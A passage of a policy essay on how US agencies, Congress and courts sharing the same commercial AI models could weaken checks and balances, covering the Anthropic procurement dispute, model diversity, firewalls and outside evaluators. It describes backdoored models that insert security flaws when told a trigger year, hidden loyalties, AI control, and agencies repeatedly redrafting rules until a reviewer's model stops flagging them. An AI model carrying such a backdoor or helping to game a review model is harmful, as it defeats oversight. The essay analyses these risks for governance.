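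Congress's own watchdog has tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, and found that all four produced information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack, FedScoop reported. The foundation therefore overstates its case when it says every capable tester is inside the executive branch. But the watchdog tested for dangerous answers, and finding a hidden loyalty may require access to weights and training data that only a developer can give. The foundation wants Congress to create an evaluator with such access outside the executive's control.

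### Conditions on "unbiased" AI

The executive branch already sets some conditions on models' answers. President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two "unbiased AI principles". A model's answers should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and its developer should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into them unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. That December, the White House budget office told agencies how to put these principles into their contracts.

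The administration argues that the government should not pay for tools that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the Founding Fathers. It presents the principles as a buyer's requirements and says the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. Companies can meet part of the requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, without handing over the model's weights.

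Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected when GSA, which handles much of the government's buying, tried to turn the policy into a standard contract clause. The objections covered the "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA took some of the comments into account and in October issued a contract policy that can be used immediately, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

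People disagree about what counts as ideological, so a cautious company has a reason to adopt the administration's view. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. A judge hearing a challenge to the administration's policy on diversity programs could therefore be using a model whose maker has to satisfy the administration on that subject.

The order does not bind Congress or the courts, and its effect on them depends on how companies comply. A company could give agencies a special system prompt, which leaves its other customers' answers unchanged, or retrain the model, which changes the answers for everyone. The order could also improve the advice all three branches get if it leads companies to remove real distortions.

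### The order to stop using Claude

The executive branch went further with Anthropic. In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department asked the company to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27, 2026, to drop those two as well.

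Just over an hour before that deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". Hegseth then announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk, a legal category for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with it. GSA ended the agreement that had offered Claude to all three branches, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*. Within about a week, the Treasury, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Veterans Affairs had cut off access.

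The Defense Department argued that it could not depend on a supplier it did not trust. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the justification, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

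Judge Rita Lin blocked the President's order and Hegseth's measures on March 26 and ruled against them permanently on August 27. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public and had denied the company a fair process. By then, neither side disputed that Anthropic could not reach, alter or shut down a model running on the department's systems. The government's lawyers had argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. They also conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

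Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim only because the company had barely argued that the President lacked the power to give such an order. Her ruling leaves agencies free to stop buying Claude for lawful reasons.

Anthropic has so far lost its second case, which concerns a designation under a different statute. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Defense Department may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s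 Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What Congress and the courts lost

The President's order applied to agencies, and there is no sign that Congress or the courts lost access to Claude. Only executive bodies appear in Lin's ruling and Axios' list of affected users. Congress and the courts lost the $1 offer, but House offices were already buying Claude from their own budgets, and Representative Luna's amendment suggests that at least one office was still using it that summer. Thomson Reuters rebuilt its legal assistant around Claude in March, during the dispute.

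The executive came closer to affecting the other branches through the companies that supply them. Under Hegseth's ban, a legal database company that also sold to the military would have had to give up either its military sales or Claude. If it dropped Claude, a judge's clerk might have found a familiar research tool running on a different model, though no court had decided to change it. In response to the ban, one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Lin held that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose the ban.

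Export controls had a wider effect. On June 12, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to keep two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from all foreign nationals, even those in the United States. Anthropic disabled both in response, for every customer, until the department lifted the controls on June 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Any congressional office or court that used those models would have lost them too. The harm was probably small, since Fable 5 had been public for only three days and Mythos 5 was open only to a small group. But the episode shows that a measure aimed at foreigners can remove a model from American users in every branch without an order to Congress or the courts.

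Losing a shared advisor leaves a branch less able to do its work, though it does not make two branches repeat the same mistake and may even push their lawyers back to reading the statute separately. A committee that relied on a model to get through an agency's documents might have to go into a hearing unprepared. A President who could cut off the committee's main research tool would have the kind of indirect hold over it that Madison warned against.

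The health department's experience suggests how quickly such reliance can grow. It gave Claude to all its staff in December 2025 and moved to disable it after the President's order. Alder (2026) reported in *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* that by October 2026 the department was planning to award Anthropic a contract without competition. The department called the services "vital", though contracting experts questioned its justification. A week later GSA expanded its own agreement with the company, while another part of the executive was removing Claude as a security risk. Agencies now get 40% off Claude, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*.

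### Knowing the reviewer's objections in advance

An agency can benefit from a shared advisor without controlling it. Before publishing the home-office rule, its lawyers may run the draft through the reviewers' model and fix the problems it flags, which is what a check should encourage. But they could also reword the rule and its justification until the model no longer flags a problem, without fixing the legal defect.

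Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models a similar problem mathematically. A government builds an AI-assisted process that either passes an official action or flags it for further scrutiny. Because the process has to be defensible, it treats similar cases alike and keeps records. A later government with worse intentions inherits the process and can try many versions of an action to learn what passes. Peterson writes about review inside the administration, but the reasoning also applies to an agency that has the same model as a committee or a court.

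The advantage comes from repeated attempts. If each version of a harmful action has a probability p of passing review and lasting long enough to matter, the chance that at least one of m versions succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

Suppose the reviewer's model misses 10% of unlawful rules. An agency that submits its first draft of an unlawful rule has a 10% chance of getting it past the model, but an agency that can privately test ten versions has a 65% chance of finding one that passes. If it does this in five areas of policy, it will almost certainly succeed in at least one. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. Versions of one rule tend to share the same flaw, which lowers the chance of success, but lawyers who read the model's objections before redrafting will raise it.

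In Peterson's model, making review more uniform helps at first because it exposes blatant violations. Once those are rare, making it more uniform can do harm, because it mostly makes the boundary between passing and failing easier to learn. Keeping records that outsiders can inspect reduces the risk throughout, while giving the same answer everywhere increases it. Limiting the agency to three attempts instead of ten also helps, reducing its chance of success in the example from 65% to 27%. If courts also reversed half of the harmful rules before they had much effect, the chance would fall to about 14%.

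These results are theoretical, and Peterson does not test them on data from real agencies. Lawyers have always tried to predict judges by studying their past opinions and rehearsing arguments in front of colleagues. But rehearsing with a model is much cheaper and involves fewer people who might object or, as Peterson notes, leak the plan.

The agency's lawyers can best predict what the model will tell reviewers if both sides share a single deployment. If they use separate ones, the lawyers do not know the clerk's system prompt, documents or exact question, and the clerk's answer may differ partly by chance. They can reduce this uncertainty by testing versions of the draft with many prompts and keeping the one that draws the fewest objections. They will find it much harder to predict what an employer's lawyer will notice when reading the statute without the model.

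## Would separate or different AI advisors protect the checks?

An agency that tests a rule on ChatGPT learns less about what a court will notice if the judge's clerk uses a different model. Some proposals would therefore give the government a wider variety of models, while others would give each branch control of its own system. The two approaches solve different problems. Two separately owned systems can make the same mistake if they run on the same model, and two very different models can both become unavailable if the executive can pressure their suppliers.

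### A different model for each branch

The most direct way to make the branches' advice less alike is to give each branch a different company's model. The labor agency might use Gemini, the committee ChatGPT and the court Claude.

*AI in Government* (prue, 2025), a blog post on the forum LessWrong, similarly proposes that governments buy a portfolio of models, from large general ones to small ones built for a single task. The strictest diversity rules would apply to national security, critical infrastructure and the courts. The post's examples include a ChatGPT update that made the model too agreeable and xAI's Grok inserting comments about South African politics into unrelated answers. Each fault affected one company's product, so these examples support having more than one supplier, but they don't show that different companies' models fail together.

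Hossain and colleagues measured error correlations of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. These figures give a rough idea of how much a second supplier would help. Suppose a leading model misses 10% of unlawful rules, a small one misses a third, and both branches always follow their models' advice.

| What the branches consult | Committee misses | Court misses | Both miss |
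|---|---|---|---|
| The same leading model | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Leading models from two companies | 10% | 10% | 4.8% |
| Leading model for the committee, small one for the court | 10% | 33% | 4.3% |
| The same two leading models in both branches, with every disagreement resolved correctly | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

Using a second company's model cuts the joint miss rate by about half in this example. The correlations don't come from legal work, so the real gain could be larger or smaller.

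Assigning different models to different branches has drawbacks. One branch may get a worse model than the others, and the best model changes from month to month. Someone would also have to assign the models, and if the White House did it, the executive would have a say in what advice judges receive. A product's name also may not identify its model, as with the legal research tools that run on Claude or GPT. No branch of the US government appears to have chosen a model in order to differ from another branch.

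### Asking several models

Officials could instead ask several models the same question, to catch errors that only one of them makes. prue calls this "ensemble governance" and would use it for critical decisions, with a person still accountable for the result.

The last row of the table covers the case where the committee and the court each ask the same two models and work out which is right whenever the models disagree. An unlawful rule then gets through only when both models miss it. The joint miss rate is the same as when each branch uses a different model, but each branch on its own misses 4.8% of unlawful rules instead of 10%. This matters when a friendly Congress doesn't review the rules and the court is the only working check.

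The gain depends on what officials do when the models disagree. In this example the models would disagree about one unlawful rule in ten, and about some lawful ones too, and each time someone would have to read the statute. An agency lawyer who wants the rule to survive could keep only the favorable memo. Having another AI system merge the answers would save time, but it could hide the disagreement, so that no one would know to check the statute. A majority vote can also do worse than the best model, as it did in the test on Colombian law.

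The Congressional Research Service plans to compare five companies' products, but to evaluate them, not to have staff consult all five on each question.

### Writing down a view first

Officials could also write down their own view before asking the AI. A clerk might spend an hour with the statute, write a tentative answer on whether a home is a workplace, list the sections that seem relevant, and then ask the model without showing it these notes. Judge Rodriguez went further and finished a whole ruling before an AI tool drafted its own version.

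The Consultative Council of European Judges, which advises the Council of Europe, comes close to recommending that judges reach their own conclusions before consulting AI. CCJE (2023) suggested that AI assessments of a case could help judges evaluate their conclusions, which assumes they have already reached some.

Writing first is meant to make branches follow their advisor less often, so it could help even if every branch uses the same model. In the earlier example, two branches that each followed a shared advisor half the time missed the same 8% of unlawful rules. If writing first led each branch to follow the advisor only a quarter of the time, the share missed by both would fall to 5%.

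The main drawback of the practice is that it takes up time officials hoped to save. It can also reduce accuracy if officials stick to a wrong first answer. If the advisor is wrong 10% of the time and officials are wrong 20% of the time, cutting uptake of its advice from a half to a quarter would raise each branch's miss rate from 15% to 17.5%, but lower the rate at which both miss from 4.5% to 3.6%. Nobody appears to have tested the practice with officials, so the size of the drop in uptake is a guess.

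### Firewalls

A firewall separates the branches' systems, but the branches can still use the same model. Each branch signs its own contract, writes its own system prompt and keeps its own logs, and no other branch can see, change or cut off its service. This protects each branch from interference by the others, but a flaw in a shared model can still cause the same mistake in every branch.

The CCJE wants judges to take part in buying, designing and controlling court technology, and to agree before anyone introduces it. It considers this especially important where a justice ministry runs the courts. It wants a body within the judiciary to supervise data protection, since supervision by the executive could threaten judges' independence. It also opposes using technology to predict how an individual judge will decide. A ban on such predictions would restrict an agency's rehearsals if the agency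 imitated a particular judge, but probably not if it only asked the same commercial model that the judge's clerk uses.

Separate contracts don't help if officials use another branch's assistant. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, suggests that agencies publish chatbots to explain their proposed rules to the public. A committee aide who used the labor agency's chatbot to understand the home-office rule would be relying on a system the agency had configured. Caputo warns that an agency might play down a rule's costs, and proposes that outsiders sample the chatbot's answers. He suggests two reviewers, the White House office that already reviews regulations and an independent body of AI experts. Congress would have reason to prefer the independent body, because the White House office is part of the executive branch.

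Better records would help each branch find out when it shares an advisor with another branch. Caputo proposes a "Model and System Dossier" for any AI system that an agency relies on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would cover the system's purpose, data, testing, supplier and changes, and would become part of the record that courts review. Caputo designed it to make agencies accountable for their AI, but a judge's clerk could also use it to find out which model the labor agency had used and consult a different one.

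Logs of what officials ask are more sensitive, because a clerk's questions can reveal what a judge is thinking and a committee's can reveal where an investigation is heading. Each branch could keep its full logs to itself and disclose only the model, its version and the kind of task.

Congress and the courts already make their own AI contracts. This separation duplicates security reviews and gives them less bargaining power than a single government-wide buyer would have. It also doesn't protect them from losing a supplier. When export controls led Anthropic to disable two models for every customer in June 2026, a separate contract would not have preserved access. Congress could pass a bill forbidding the executive to interrupt another branch's service, but the President could veto it.

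A second supplier is easier to arrange. According to prue, the Defense Department required from the 1960s to the 1980s that at least two plants be able to make each critical electronic component. A committee could similarly test another company's model in advance and keep its own prompts and documents in a form that either model can use. But most leading models run on Nvidia's chips, as prue points out, so a fault in those chips could disable both models.

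### Systems that a branch runs itself

A branch could go further and build or run its own AI system. No outside company could then withdraw it, and no other branch would control its settings. Brazil's courts have partly done this.

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) oversees the administration of most of the country's courts. CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) sets rules for how those courts develop, buy and use AI. It created a national committee and, as first written, gave votes only to council members, judges, court staff and representatives of judges' training schools. Lawyers, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society had seats without a vote, and the executive had no seat.

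The committee exists in practice. CNJ's *Portaria Presidência nº 270 de 27 de agosto de 2025* (2025) appointed its members. CNJ's *Ata n. 2395889* (2025) records a November meeting that covered training and a survey of the courts' AI projects. In March 2026 the CNJ changed the committee's membership rules.

Brazilian judges may still use commercial chatbots, preferably through access their court provides and monitors. But they may not use private or external models for purposes the resolution classifies as high-risk. Courts may adopt only open-source tools or commercial ones they can customize for local needs. Court data must stay isolated from outsiders, whether the system runs in the court's own data center or a company's cloud.

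The CNJ also addresses the problem of clerks not knowing which model has answered. Electronic case systems that use AI must show the models and their versions on the main screen. When generative AI helps write a judicial document, the court's internal system must automatically record that AI was used, though the judge may decide whether to mention it in the decision. American courts could copy both rules without building their own model.

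These rules protect judges from the executive mainly by keeping control inside the judiciary. They do less to vary the advice judges receive. The resolution discourages a court from developing a system if another court already has a compatible one with the same aims. This saves money, but it could lead a trial court and the court that hears its appeals to use the same tool. Tamer (2025), in *Regulação da inteligência artificial no Judiciário brasileiro*, also notes that the resolution does not apply to the Supreme Federal Court, which makes the final decision in conflicts between the branches.

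The CCJE explains why judges might want this much control. In several European countries the executive is responsible for court technology, and a few private companies control most AI. The judges worry that if a tool tells them what most of their colleagues would decide, more of them will follow and strengthen the trend. Whoever designs the tool would then influence their decisions. But the CCJE's opinion is advisory, and when it surveyed member states in 2023, few courts used AI for more than tasks such as dictation, translation and removing names from judgments.

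Running a system is expensive, and courts depend on the other branches for the money. The CCJE warns governments not to treat technology as a way to cut court budgets, because systems need updates, judges need regular training, and courts may have to pay more to attract specialists. An in-house system may also perform worse than a commercial one, or may be a commercial model relabeled as the court's own.

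The nearest equivalent in Congress is the Senate's planned in-house language model, which for now is mostly a request to hire a data scientist.

### An evaluator outside the executive

The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to authorize an evaluator to test the AI models that government uses, including the ordinary commercial versions in congressional offices. The evaluator would look for hidden objectives, especially loyalty to someone in the executive branch, report to Congress, and publish what it could. The foundation would place the evaluator in the Government Accountability Office (GAO) or in a new body with similar independence from the President.

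A new body would now be harder to protect. According to Caputo, the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended Congress's long-standing power to shield the heads of expert agencies from removal by the President. If Congress set up the evaluator as an independent agency of the old kind, a President could probably dismiss its leaders after an unwelcome report.

GAO belongs to the legislative branch, which avoids that problem but limits what it can do. Under *Bowsher v. Synar*, an official Congress can remove may not execute the laws. GAO could probably test a model and publish the results, but it could not order an agency to stop using the model.

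Caputo would also have GAO audit agencies' AI, along with the Commerce Department's AI testing center and the inspectors general who investigate agencies from within. He notes that auditors inside an agency may share the blind spots of the people they audit. The executive also has more direct power over them than over GAO. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda by legal scholars, cites the recent mass firings of inspectors general as one reason to doubt that existing safeguards are strong enough.

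Getting enough access to the models is the hardest practical problem for outside testers. The Foundation for American Innovation cites an experiment with models that wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Someone who could only ask the models questions would have to find the trigger by chance. The foundation suggests that nonprofits start testing commercial models without waiting for Congress, but most nonprofits could only ask questions. It hopes that companies will cooperate, because a developer under pressure to slant a model could then truthfully reply that outsiders would notice, though that reply is convincing only if the outsiders are good at finding such changes.

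Banerjee and Aarne treat audits of finished models as one of four defenses, along with securing the computers on which models are built, checking the training data, and "AI control", which means limiting the harm a model can do even if someone has tampered with it. GAO would need new technical staff to assess any of these.

The same evaluator could look for honest mistakes that several models share. GAO already receives a copy of every new rule under the Congressional Review Act. Its staff could plant legal defects in draft rules, ask each leading model to review them as an agency lawyer, a committee aide and a clerk would, and publish the defects that all the models missed. Planted defects would work better than rules that famously lost in court, because the models may have learned those outcomes in training. The results would help every branch, and GAO would not need to see what any judge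 had asked a model.

### Public and open models

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose that open-source, public and private models develop in competition. They compare this competition to antitrust policy under Franklin Roosevelt, which aimed to stop private firms from gaining almost governmental power over essential services. They also propose public AI infrastructure, similar to a public utility, so that the state and the public don't depend entirely on companies for AI.

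An open-weight model gives a branch some protection. Once a court has downloaded a copy, neither the developer nor the White House can alter it or switch it off remotely. Auditors can examine the weights, which they usually can't do with a commercial model. But openness doesn't make the model's mistakes less common. If Congress, the courts and the agencies all adopted the same public model, they would be back in the situation described in the first row of the table.

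*The Digital Gorilla* treats the state as one actor, alongside people, enterprises and AI itself, so it doesn't specify which branch would run a public model. If the executive ran it, Congress and the courts would depend on the branch they are supposed to check instead of on a company. Publishing the weights would reduce this danger, since each branch could run its own copy and confirm that it matched the published one.

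To run its own model, each branch would have to pay for computers and staff, and replace the model as it went out of date. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recognize that too much distribution scatters effort and too much centralization creates single points of failure. They also warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall. The closest thing American courts now have to their own model is probably the open-weight model that Thomson Reuters adapted for part of CoCounsel, but the company runs it.

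### The case for giving Congress and the courts better tools first

All of these remedies take time or money, and Congress and the courts are already behind. If separation leaves them with worse tools than the agencies have, or the same tools two years later, it could do more damage than a shared advisor would.

The Lawfare agenda says AI is likely to strengthen the executive more than the other branches. The President commands a single organization with many tasks to hand over to AI, while Congress has to get hundreds of members to agree. AI agents would also lack the motives that lead some human officials to refuse an unlawful order or leak it to the press. And when an agency acts faster, a court has less time to step in. Checks outside the executive would therefore have more to catch, with less help from officials inside it. The agenda suggests that keeping the balance "may require differential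 acceleration" of AI in the other branches, especially the courts. It poses this as a research question and asks which tools could narrow the gap without compromising other judicial values.

Caputo describes how far reviewers had fallen behind the agencies they check, even before AI. The government needs more expertise to deal with complicated problems, but that expertise makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether it is doing its job properly. The Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number in an air-quality standard, handling 700,000 comments and publishing a 200-page explanation. A few committee staff can't examine that in detail. Judges have the same difficulty. During the deliberations in *Chevron*, which depended on technical questions about emissions, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

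The case for keeping reviewers away from a shared advisor is weaker when they already can't assess the agency's work themselves. A judge who can't follow the record and accepts the agency's account isn't exercising independent judgment, so sharing an advisor wouldn't take it away. A committee that lacks the staff to read the files is in much the same position. An AI system that the agency also uses may give these reviewers their first chance to question the agency's reasoning. Caputo imagines congressional staff asking such a system which assumptions drive a cost estimate and how the result would change under different ones.

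People inside Congress make the same argument. One person familiar with the House's operations told The Washington Post that if Congress did not keep pace with the executive branch, "then we're not performing effective oversight." The gap is real, since Senate offices still lacked approval for the most advanced models in September.

A hypothetical example shows when this argument holds. Suppose agencies use AI to produce records so long and technical that a committee and a court without AI each miss 40% of unlawful rules. Even if their errors are independent, 16% of unlawful rules get past both. If both always followed one shared advisor that misses 10%, only 10% would get past both. In this example, the shared advisor is better whenever unaided reviewers would each miss more than about 32%.

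In the table's third row, giving the court a small, unusual model produces the lowest joint miss rate, 4.3%, but only if the committee is also checking. If the committee has no interest in challenging the President, the court's model misses a third of unlawful rules, compared with a tenth for a leading model. Levinson and Pildes's work suggests that committees will often lack that interest, because one party frequently controls both Congress and the White House.

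So the capability argument is a good reason not to ban AI from Congress and the courts, and not to make either rely on a second-rate model for the sake of variety. It is a weaker reason for them to rely on the agency's model alone, because several companies sell models of similar ability. AI also will not make legislators oversee an agency if they do not want to, as Caputo concedes.

Congress could also become more capable by hiring people. It set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1974 to advise it on new science and technology, but the office closed in 1995 after Newt Gingrich became Speaker of the House. Moran (2026) argues in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that Congress should rebuild the office because it gave lawmakers a source of information besides the industry. Six of the largest technology companies now employ about two lobbyists for every three members of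 Congress. Caputo also mentions reviving the office, and suggests that GAO, the Congressional Research Service and the Congressional Budget Office build and maintain AI tools for oversight.

Specialists who can read the agency's record for themselves would make Congress less dependent on the executive and on any one model. They would cost more than a chatbot subscription and take longer to put in place, and they would be less independent if they all started by asking the same model. The office would also advise only Congress, so the courts would need a different source of expertise.

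### Equal tools with less dependence

The best measures let each branch use the strongest model it can get and change how the branch controls or uses it, so no judge or committee has to accept worse advice. These measures include separate contracts and system prompts, a backup supplier, a public record of which model each branch uses, and an outside evaluator. Replacing a leading commercial model with an in-house or open-weight one is riskier, but such models could provide a second opinion or serve as a backup if a company withdraws its service. Brazil's ban on external models for high-risk work is the hardest measure to reconcile with giving each branch an equally capable model, unless its courts can build something comparable.

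Extra readings take time, so officials would have to save them for important questions. prue would set stricter requirements for more critical uses. For checks between branches, the time is probably best spent on whether an agency has legal authority for its actions, since a mistake there can defeat the whole check. A list of hearing witnesses or a draft press release doesn't need a second model.

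For the home-office rule, the labor agency would disclose that it had used, say, Gemini to analyze its authority. The judge's clerk would read the statute and write half a page on what "workplaces" means. The clerk would then give the full statute and the leading cases to a leading model from another company, and ask it for the best argument on each side and any section that neither party had cited. The committee's counsel would do the same with a model and prompt of the committee's choosing. If the models disagreed with each other or with the clerk's half page, someone would reread the statute.

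This might add a few hours to a case that lasts months. It would give the clerk and the counsel a fair chance of finding the little-known section that exempts private homes, even if the agency's model left it out. If every model left it out, they would have to find it themselves when they first read the statute.
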